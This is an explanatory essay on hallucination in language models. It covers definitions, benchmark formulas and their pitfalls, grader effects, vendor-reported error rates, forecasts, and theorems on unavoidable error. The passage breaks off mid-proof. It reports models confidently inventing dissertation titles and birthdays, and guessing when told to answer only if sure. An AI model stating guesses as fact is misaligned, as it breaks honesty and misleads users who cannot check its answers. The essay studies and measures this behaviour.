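# Hallucination in Language Models and the Choice Between Powerful and Dependable Tools

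## What a hallucination is and how it is measured

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false, or that the model's source material does not support. Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in fluent prose. False answers are usually as fluent as true ones. Doctors and lawyers now ask these models expert questions, so it matters how often the answers are wrong and whether a reader can detect the errors from the answers alone.

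Some people who study hallucination expect the errors to fade as models improve, while others think some will remain whatever engineers do. A third group hopes to make models dependable by training them to decline to answer and to look things up. Others would use narrower tools instead of general-purpose models for high-stakes work. All of these groups quote error rates, which are easy to misread.

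Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of a hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai is the paper's first author, so the right answer was not in doubt. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. DeepSeek's model gave a different title, at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave another, at MIT in 2007. None of them gave the right title or the right year, which was 2001. But each title is plausible for a machine-learning researcher's dissertation, and a reader who couldn't check the original would have no reason to prefer one of them or to reject all three.

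### How a model comes to state a fact

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers and has no list of dissertations to look up. Engineers set the numbers in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection, and in doing so it learns most of the facts it can later state from memory. It learns a fact like the capital of France, which thousands of documents repeat, much better than the title of one computer scientist's dissertation, which may appear in only a handful of places. But dissertation titles in general are common, so the model learns what they look like and can produce a convincing one even if it has not learned the real one. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would cause some errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

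The second stage, post-training, turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Engineers show it examples of instructions and good replies, and use reinforcement learning to make responses more likely if they score well with human or automatic judges. This stage strongly influences whether a model declines, meaning that it says "I don't know" or otherwise does not answer. A model that is told it can decline may still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues attribute such guessing largely to tests that give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for admitting ignorance.

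Whether a model can look things up when it is asked a question also matters. The dissertation question was closed-book, meaning that none of the three models searched the web and each relied only on its training. With retrieval, software first fetches documents or search results and gives them to the model, which then uses them to write its answer. This helps when the software finds the right document, but it also adds new sources of error, since the search may return the wrong document or the model may misreport the right one.

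A model's own knowledge still matters when it can retrieve information. The launch article for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a knowledge test from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the example of a question about "MCP". In context, this clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know this term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and find pages about something else.

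### Kinds of error

The broadest division is between factuality, which is agreement with the world, and faithfulness, which is agreement with a document the model was given. Suppose a model summarises an article about a firm that lost two million dollars last year. A summary that reports a profit instead is unfaithful, and presumably false as well. A summary that adds that the chief executive has resigned, which the article doesn't mention, is unfaithful even if the resignation happened. If the journalist got the loss wrong, a faithful summary repeats the mistake. A tool can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

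Research on summarisation also distinguishes "intrinsic" from "extrinsic" hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, like the invented profit. An extrinsic one adds something that nobody can check against the source, like the resignation. Kalai and colleagues extend these terms to questions that come without a document. They define an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the user's prompt. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which can be answered from the prompt alone, it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. They define an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or external reality, which covers the dissertation titles. The two uses of "extrinsic" differ because an unverifiable addition to a summary may turn out to be true, unlike a statement that contradicts reality.

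Errors also differ in whether they change when the question is repeated. DeepSeek-V3 invented the birthdays at random, so anyone who asked it three times would have noticed a problem. But if much of the training text repeats a popular misconception, a model may learn it and give it in the same words every time, and asking again only makes the answer seem more reliable.

Measures differ in how they score a long answer with one false detail. If a legal memo contains sixty statements and fifty-nine are right, counting statements would make it 98% correct. Kalai and colleagues would count the whole memo as an error, because their definition covers any response with one or more plausible falsehoods. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a compromise for Harvey LAB-AA, a test in which models draft legal documents from a case file. Graders separate material errors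 from minor ones. A single material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero, however good the rest of the work, while minor ones are recorded but do not affect the score. The rule has some basis in what professionals want. In preference studies by Harvey, a legal AI company, human experts named hallucinations as a primary factor in choosing between two otherwise comprehensive responses.

### A disputed word

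Some people dislike the word "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues use it but note that the error differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication". Others favour "confabulation", a clinical term for the false stories that some patients produce to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive.

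The word "hallucination" probably matters less than what people count as one, and they disagree widely about that. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues also surveyed a small sample of 24 first authors of these papers. Twenty-three thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that they had done so in their own work.

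Their own definition is strict: a hallucination is a wrong answer that the model gives without any sign of doubt. To sort such errors further, they propose putting the same question to the model again in about ten paraphrases that add no hints. What comes back decides the label:

- If any version of the question brings out the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The model can reach the fact but does not reach it reliably.
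- If every answer is wrong and the model never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation".
- If every answer is wrong but the model expresses doubt at least once, the case is one of expressed uncertainty, and Kim and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination at all.

A better-phrased prompt may fix a semantic illusion, while fixing a confabulation probably requires outside information or more training. The labels are somewhat imprecise, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. One more paraphrase might always bring out the right answer, so the number of confabulations is only an upper limit on the number of questions the model would get wrong under any phrasing. A confabulation in this sense also need not be a consistently learned falsehood. The model can give a different wrong answer each time, so the birthday question might well belong to this class.

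A good argument for the strict definition is that a wrong answer does less harm with a warning than without one. However, the most widely quoted tests do not use this definition.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests closed-book knowledge and records whether a model declined to answer as well as whether it was right. A program built on a language model writes the questions from facts in authoritative academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as a name or a date.

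The program then revises or removes weak questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" had too many possible answers, so the program revised it to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation because the question tested knowledge of a particular page rather than the programming language. Jackson and colleagues also tested every question on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. Because the questions were selected for difficulty, an error rate on AA-Omniscience does not estimate how often a model errs on the questions people ordinarily ask it.

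The model under test gets no documents and no search. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, and they add that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model, the grader, then compares the reply with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

- "24.8" is correct.
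- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but lacks the required detail.
- "28.0" is incorrect.
- A reply that the model is not certain of the value without checking a source counts as not attempted.

A hedged guess, such as "perhaps 28, though I'm not sure", still gives an answer, so it would presumably count as incorrect under these rules. Kim and colleagues would instead classify it as expressed uncertainty.

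Three measures come out of the four grades. Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct ones, *i* for incorrect ones and *a* for questions that the model did not attempt. Then:

- accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer, so it mainly measures restraint. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues called the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. It runs from −100 to 100.

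Jackson and colleagues chose to weight right and wrong answers equally in the net score. The general scheme, which they took from earlier work, allows a penalty of any size for a wrong answer, and they set it to one. They also point out the odd result that a model declining every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of the original 6,000. It removed the 600 questions from the first version that it had made public, as well as saturated questions, which had become too easy to distinguish between models. It also added new questions and fixed some that were ambiguous or contained errors. Most models score lower on the new set because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

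Publishing a test's questions is risky because they can end up in training data. Version 1.1 has both public and private questions, which makes it possible to check for this. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, compares the net scores of 86 models on the two sets at launch. The average difference was 0.2 points and the correlation was 0.991, so there was little sign at that stage that any model had an advantage on the public questions.

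### One model, one hundred questions

Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, has the highest accuracy on that page, at 68%, and a net score of 46. If it answered 100 questions in line with those averages, it would get 68 right. The net score is the number right minus the number wrong, so it would get 22 wrong. It would decline the other 10 or answer them only partly right. It would therefore give wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions it did not get right, a hallucination rate of roughly 70%.

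Someone who relies on the model receives about 90 answers, of which 22 are wrong, an error rate of about 24%. That is about a third of the headline figure of 70%, which does not mean that most of what the model states is false. An error rate of 24% is still high for anyone who cannot tell which answers are wrong.

The estimate of 24% treats all ten leftover questions as declined, which is not quite right. In an earlier report on the same model, using the old question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of questions and got 67.2% right, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Those figures imply that it got about 24% of all questions wrong and a little over 2% partly right. If the share of partly right answers is similar on the new questions, they barely change the estimate.

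The hallucination rate is also awkward because its denominator leaves out correct answers, so a very knowledgeable model can have a high rate and make few mistakes. Suppose a model gets 90 questions right, gets 7 wrong and declines 3. Its hallucination rate is 70%, about the same as Fable 5.1's, but only 7% of its answers are wrong.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon behaves differently from Fable 5.1. It has the best net score on the page, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The only combination of right and wrong answers that fits both numbers is about 59 right and 5 wrong.

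| Out of 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partly right | 10 | 36 |
| Hallucination rate | about 70% | 11% |
| Error rate among answers given | about 24% | 7–8% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answers nine more questions correctly but also gives seventeen more wrong answers. The better tool depends on how bad a wrong answer is for the person who receives it, so no formula with fixed weights can identify the better one for everyone.

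### Why one model gets conflicting figures

SimpleQA Verified is the most similar to AA-Omniscience of the well-known tests. Researchers at Google published it in 2025 as a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, an earlier test by OpenAI. The questions are short and closed-book, have a single answer each, and test general knowledge more than professional expertise. As in AA-Omniscience, a model can decline to answer. The main difference is that the headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

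Wrong answers lower the F1 score, but less than they lower a net score. Using the counts in the table, and treating every leftover question as declined, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon both have an F1 of about 72. Fable 5.1 leads by nine points on plain accuracy, the two are level on F1, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads by eight points on net score. Only the scoring rule differs between these comparisons, which is a reason to be wary of any ranking given without its formula.

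Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a different kind of leaderboard. Each model summarizes a set of documents, using only what each document contains. A classifier judges whether the document supports the summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail. The test measures faithfulness to the document, so a summary can fail for adding a true fact from elsewhere or pass while repeating the document's mistakes. A model needs no special knowledge to do well on it.

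Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 4%, but a rate of about 12% on Vectara's leaderboard. The two rates measure different things, so they don't show that Argon is three times less reliable when given a document.

The 4% is a share of the questions that Argon failed to answer correctly, while the 12% is a share of all its summaries. Argon also gets its low rate on AA-Omniscience largely by declining to answer. It is not among the top three models by net score, and the third-place model scored 46. Combined with a hallucination rate of 4%, this means that Argon answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. It declines to answer most of the others. A model summarizing a document has much less reason to decline, because the document contains the material it needs.

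Output length also affects the measured rate. An answer on AA-Omniscience is a single name or number, but a summary may contain ten or more statements, and one unsupported statement is enough for the whole summary to count as a hallucination. A rate of 12% per summary can therefore come from a quite low rate per statement. If a summary made ten statements and each independently had a 1.3% chance of being unsupported, about 12% of summaries would contain at least one unsupported statement. Averaging the Vectara and AA-Omniscience figures would not measure performance on either task, so someone choosing a tool to summarise medical records should still look first at the Vectara figure, and someone who wants closed-book answers to expert questions should look at AA-Omniscience.

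### Automatic graders

AA-Omniscience requires 3,000 judgements for every model. Human graders would be slow and expensive, so a language model does the grading, and its mistakes affect the published score.

Grading is fairly easy with a reference answer to compare against, but some cases are borderline, such as whether "25" is partially correct or incorrect when the reference is 24.8. For Fable 5.1, moving one question in a hundred from "incorrect" to "partially correct" would not change accuracy, but it would raise the net score by one point and lower the hallucination rate by about three points, from 22 in 32 to 21 in 32. That denominator shrinks as a model knows more, so a few doubtful gradings have a larger effect on the rate.

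Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview as their first grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. A later Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then replaced it. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, again citing strong agreement with human judgement, and changed the graders of two other tests at the same time. It then updated its published scores, which changed even though the tested models had not.

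The shift seems to have been small. Artificial Analysis reported that most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, which combines AA-Omniscience with other tests. The largest change was a gain of 2.7 points for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. These figures do not isolate the effect on AA-Omniscience, and the same update included a new version of another test in the index, so the graders may not account for all of the movement. Still, a small difference between a July 2026 score and a September 2026 score is weak evidence about the models.

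Grading is harder when there is no reference answer. Vectara's classifier has to determine whether a whole document supports a whole summary, and its false alarms raise the measured hallucination rate. If it wrongly flagged 3% of sound summaries, a model that never made a mistake would show a hallucination rate of 3%. An error of that size matters little for a model with a rate of 30%, but a lot when comparing two models at 3% and 5%.

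The legal drafting test, Harvey LAB-AA, has the most elaborate procedure of the tests described here. One automatic judge reads the finished document against the case file, lists statements that look false, and quotes the evidence. A second judge re-examines each item and upholds it, drops it or changes its severity. It is instructed to favour dismissing doubtful ones. A separate panel of three models from different companies grades the rest of the work. Artificial Analysis checked whether these judges favoured models from their own company and found minimal bias.

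The hallucination check is deliberately narrow. It covers statements that contradict the case file, material attributed to documents that do not contain it, and claims about the matter that have no basis in the record. It does not cover the law itself, so a memo that cites a nonexistent court decision could pass.

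## The view that errors will fade as models improve

Some developers of language models regard hallucination as a defect of early versions that better training will remove, and a few have predicted when. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Nieman Lab, his prediction led to a proposed bet among several AI experts on the timing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more cautious that summer and expected the problem to get much better within about two years, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reported a bolder forecast by a former Google researcher.

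The forecasts that hallucinations would end were wrong. Traders on the play-money prediction market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* at one point put the chance of a "yes" at only 8%, and in late 2026 the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience still gets about a quarter of its answers to the test's hard questions wrong. Altman's milder forecast held up better, as did Suleyman's later one, in *Agents of action*, that AI in 2025 would be "way smarter and more accurate".

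A missed deadline is only weak evidence against the view, since errors may be fading more slowly than Suleyman expected. A columnist in TechRadar's *Hallucinations are dropping in ChatGPT* still holds it: "Eventually, AI won't hallucinate, it won't make a mistake." The columnist cites the speed of development and compares it to Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is a weak argument, because a falling error rate can level off well above zero. OpenAI makes a narrower claim in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that the model makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than the one before it. The best argument for expecting further improvement is that several known mechanisms reduce errors, and developers can push each of them further.

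### How better models could make fewer errors

The simplest way models could make fewer errors is by getting larger. A larger model has more numbers in which to store facts, so it can retain facts that appear less often in the training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a large open model of the time, got about 25% of questions right when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. Larger models learned rare facts better than smaller ones, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest facts. Increasing size alone therefore looks like a slow way to fix those errors.

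Post-training can also reward a model for getting facts right. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu*, a February 2026 table of results on a medical test, lists the Chinese model Baichuan-M3 with and without this kind of training, called "fact-aware" reinforcement learning. The "refuted rate", which covers claims that a fact-check contradicts, was 4.68% without it and 2.45% with it. The rate of claims that the check could not settle also fell, from 3.64% to 2.07%, so the model did not simply swap false claims for uncheckable ones. It may have made fewer claims overall, which the two rates do not measure.

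Step-by-step reasoning lets a model check a draft before it answers. Reasoning models write out long working first, and reinforcement learning favours working that leads to good answers. This helps most when the model can derive the answer. DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, counts them correctly by going through the word letter by letter.

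Longer reasoning can't reveal a stranger's birthday, though, and it can increase errors. OpenAI tested several models without web search on FActScore, which splits biographies into separate claims and checks each one. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the reasoning model o3 has an error rate of 24.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason before answering. OpenAI's next reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, had a rate of 3.7%. So reasoning does not seem to raise the error rate inevitably, but a laboratory can't rely on it to reduce errors.

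The last mechanism is a signal inside the model about whether it knows something. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They found a group of features, active by default, that lead the model to say it can't answer. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a second group of features suppresses the first and the model answers. The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the first group stays active and the model declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

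This suggests that at least some hallucinations occur because the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a famous paper he did not write. Adam Kalai's dissertation may be a similar case. If the signal already exists, further training could make it track more closely whether the model has the particular fact, and the model would then decline more of the questions it now gets wrong.

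### OpenAI's comparisons between its models

OpenAI has published a long series of these comparisons. The most widely quoted use HealthBench, which ICT&health's *How well does OpenAI’s GPT-5 answer health questions?* describes as containing 5,000 health scenarios validated by medical professionals. OpenAI measured inaccuracies on an especially difficult part of it, along with errors in urgent situations. OpenAI also checked responses to prompts from real ChatGPT use, with web search available, for *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The table gives error rates in per cent, with each GPT-5 model next to the one it replaced.

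| Test | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies, difficult health conversations | 15.8 | 3.6 | 12.9 | 1.6 |
| Errors in urgent health situations | 20.6 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Incorrect claims, ChatGPT traffic | 12.9 | 9.6 | 12.7 | 4.5 |
| Responses with a major incorrect claim, ChatGPT traffic | 20.6 | 11.6 | 22.0 | 4.8 |

ICT&health reported that inaccuracies in difficult health conversations fell from 15.8% to 1.6%. That drop reflects both a new generation of model and a switch to reasoning. OpenAI lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. Within those pairs, inaccuracies fell by a factor of about four without extended reasoning and about eight with it. Even without extended reasoning, gpt-5-main made far fewer errors than o3, so most of the gain probably came from training.

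Progress on ordinary ChatGPT traffic was smaller. The share of incorrect claims fell by about a quarter from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, and by almost two-thirds from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. Since gpt-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7, the second improvement did not come from making far fewer claims. The gains in health were probably larger partly because OpenAI singled out health, along with writing and coding, for improvement in GPT-5.

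Error rates in the next releases rose before they fell. Aigazine reports OpenAI's figures from a test on thousands of prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, in which an AI grader with web access checked the responses. The rate of incorrect claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%. GPT-5 Thinking's 1.1% is also much lower than the 4.5% in the table for nominally the same model. The test presumably changed more than the model did, so the two sets of figures can't be combined into a single downward trend.

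In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast and inexpensive model. Crónica Viva's *OpenAI presenta GPT-6.1 Terra, con mejor comprensión visual y menos errores factuales* (2026) reports that in an internal OpenAI test at low reasoning effort, the error rate was 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 16.7% for its successor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* lists the new model's standard prices at half those of the old one. However, Blake (2026) notes in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* that the new model still fails on about one response in six.

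These rates are so high because OpenAI chose difficult prompts. The test is very likely the one described in the GPT-6 Astra card and listed for GPT-6.1 Terra in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It consists of anonymised ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. OpenAI records whether the new model's response contains any error and, separately, whether it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI warns that the rates will be much higher than in normal use.

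Selecting prompts this way can also exaggerate how much newer models have improved. Suppose two models each err on 10% of questions, independently of each other. If a tester collects the first model's mistakes and puts those questions to both, the first will have an error rate near 100%, provided it repeats its mistakes, and the second will have a rate of about 10%, even though neither model is better. If users flagged some of the conversations while talking to GPT-5.6 models, this effect could explain part of the gap between 53.6% and 16.7%. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The low reasoning effort probably adds to it as well, because OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra that the gains were largest at the fastest settings with the least reasoning.

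Broader health scores have moved less. On HealthBench Professional, which tests tasks that clinicians bring to a model, GPT-6 Astra had a length-adjusted score of 64.7 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol had 60.5. Both scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus. These scores reflect completeness as well as accuracy, so they are not error rates. OpenAI also had to correct Astra's HealthBench results nineteen days after publishing the card because it had misconfigured the tests. That mistake alone is reason enough for outside checks of self-reported figures, and companies also have an interest in good results.

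Early reactions to GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, were mixed. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), contrasts the model's strong benchmark results with developers' complaints about unstable behaviour and a rising hallucination rate. Complaints in the first days after a release are poor evidence of an error rate. Still, after GPT-5.1, it would not be surprising if a new version were more capable but less factual.

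### Compared with whom?

The view does not require errors to reach zero. Doctors and lawyers make mistakes too, and a tool that made fewer could be worth using even if it sometimes invented things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2025 that models had already reached this point in some respects. He suspected that they "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", though he added that it depends on how one measures it (BusinessGhana, *AI models hallucinate less than humans*). Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) limits the claim to well-defined factual settings.

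Amodei is almost certainly right about closed-book tests across dozens of fields, since hardly anyone could answer AA-Omniscience's questions on law, medicine and software engineering from memory. But people take legal questions to lawyers and medical questions to doctors, and a doctor who is unsure of a dose can look it up. The fair comparison is with a professional who works in their own field and has the usual references available.

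HealthBench offers a closer comparison. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that its models outperformed doctors on it in 2025. Doctors replied to the same kinds of conversation, and graders scored all the replies against lists of criteria. OpenAI acknowledges that this scoring can favour longer answers, which have more chances to meet a criterion. A doctor who writes three correct sentences can therefore score lower than a model that writes three pages. The result is good evidence that models write thorough replies, but weaker evidence that they make fewer errors than doctors.

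Error rates from medical practice don't settle the question either. Singh, Meyer and Thomas estimated in 2014 that about 5% of adults in American outpatient care experience a diagnostic error each year. That figure isn't directly comparable to gpt-5-thinking's 1.6%, because it counts patients over a year of care, while the 1.6% comes from test conversations in which nobody examined a patient.

Surprising errors, which Amodei remarked on, can be harder to catch than familiar ones. Pharmacists know the usual slips in prescriptions, such as a misplaced decimal point, and look for them. Suppose a professional makes five errors in a hundred cases and colleagues catch four, while a model makes three and colleagues catch only one. The model makes fewer errors, but two get through instead of one. A lower error rate is an advantage only if the remaining errors are about as easy to catch and no more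 harmful.

### Rare and specialised questions

The main objection to the optimistic view is that the average error rate can fall while the rate on some questions stays the same. Suppose 95% of questions are common ones, which a model gets wrong 1% of the time, and 5% are specialised ones, which it gets wrong 30% of the time. The average error rate is 2.45%. If training cuts the rate on common questions to 0.2% but doesn't change the rate on specialised ones, the average drops to 1.69%. The developer can truthfully announce about 30% fewer errors, roughly the improvement from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, while a specialist still gets a wrong answer three times in ten.

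Optimists can reply that some of the largest improvements came on difficult material, such as the hard health conversations and the prompts that users had flagged. They can also answer the theorists who have argued that any language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, a mathematician at the University of Hong Kong, accepts this claim in the talk *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, but denies that it explains the errors people meet in practice. An infinite set of inputs can still be a tiny share of what people ask. For example, there are infinitely many possible prompts of more than a million words, but almost nobody sends one. With enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination on a typical prompt could in principle become negligible.

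Suzuki's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks the theorem makes high error rates unavoidable. It helps specialists less, because a negligible probability of error across all prompts is an average. An oncologist's questions about a rare tumour are also a tiny share of all prompts, and rare subjects lack good training data.

OpenAI's health results are a stronger reply, since health is a specialised field and errors there fell substantially. But health is also among the most common uses of ChatGPT, and OpenAI chose to work on it and had a test with thousands of scenarios to measure progress. A laboratory has much less reason to do the same for maritime insurance law. If errors fade through this kind of targeted work, they will probably fade first in fields where many people ask questions and someone measures the errors.

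## The view that some error cannot be removed

Targeted work can reduce errors in a field, but it may never reduce them to zero. Since 2023, several research groups have proved that, under certain assumptions, a language model makes some errors however good its training data are. None of these theorems covers every possible system, although people often cite them as proof that hallucination is inevitable. A program that replies "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, so each theorem has to assume something that excludes such a program. How much a theorem matters in practice depends on whether its assumptions describe a tool that people would want to use.

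### Facts that appear only once

The theorem closest to everyday errors comes from Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as a person's birthday or what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rule that makes 572 smaller than 120,523, but no rule gives a stranger's birthday. Kalai and Vempala make the model's task easier than it is in real life and still find errors. They assume that:

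- every statement in the training text is true;
- plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, as with the 364 wrong dates for every birthday;
- nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement likelier to be true than another;
- the model is calibrated.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if all the statements it produces with a given probability have an average frequency in real text equal to that probability.

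To see why such a model makes errors, imagine 100 people whose birthdays are equally likely to come up in writing, and a training text with 160 birthday statements picked at random. On average, about 20 of the people never come up, so the next birthday statement has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. A reader of the training text could estimate this chance without knowing how many people there are, by counting the statements that are the only mention of a person's birthday. There will be about 32 of these, which is 20% of the 160. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to approximate the probability of seeing something new.

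A calibrated model reproduces this feature of real text. About 20% of its birthday statements are about people whose birthdays it has never seen, and since it can only guess the date, 364 out of 365 of those statements are wrong. Its error rate is therefore just under 20%. In general:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − two corrections

The errors fall on birthdays that the model never saw. It may have memorised all the birthdays it saw once, which only indicate how many unseen ones there are.

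One of the corrections shrinks as the training set grows. The other, at 99% confidence, is 300 times the ratio of facts to plausible falsehoods. This correction is negligible for reports of who ate what, where and why, because they have an enormous number of false versions. For birthdays, if only the date can vary, it is 300/364, or 82%, so the 2023 formula guarantees almost nothing about them. Later work reduced the correction for birthdays to about half a percentage point.

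Nobody can prove a much higher minimum error rate in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple program that mostly repeats facts from its training text and otherwise picks unseen statements at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is no higher than the share of facts that appear only once in that text.

They also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can give up calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined how much this would help. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training text. If only a tiny share of unseen statements are true and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, almost everything the model adds to its training text is false, whether it is calibrated or not. In the birthday example, a model that makes only 5% of its statements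 about unseen people has an error rate of about 5% instead of 20%, but only because it says fewer new things. Das and Srivastava also show that adding training data cannot by itself eliminate the errors of a model that still innovates.

This result is weaker than it sounds. It treats a statement as a fact only if the source of the training text contains it, so a correct inference that goes beyond the source counts as a hallucination. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so a model has no basis for inferring which ones are. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for medicine or law, where people use a model partly to apply general knowledge to new cases.

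### Telling true statements from false ones

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to errors of every kind by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the task of classifying a given statement as valid or erroneous, which they call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the statements in the classification test are true and drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random.

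Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. Write |V| for the number of valid statements and |E| for the number of erroneous ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is then:

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at this one threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in real text.

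In the example of the 100 people, there are 100 true birthday statements and 36,400 false ones, so the threshold is 1 in 36,400. Suppose the model has learned 80 of the birthdays and generates each with a probability of 1%. It spreads the remaining 20% of the probability evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people. Each of these has a probability of 1 in 36,500, just under the threshold, so the classifier accepts the 80 learned birthdays and rejects everything else.

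The classifier's only mistakes are the 20 true birthdays it rejects. These make up a fifth of the true half of the test, so its classification error is 10%. Doubling this gives 20%, from which the theorem subtracts |V|/|E| and δ. The first is 0.3 percentage points, and the second is zero because the accepted statements have a total probability of 80% both in the model and in real text. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 19.7%. Its actual rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

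The proof handles statements above and below the threshold separately.

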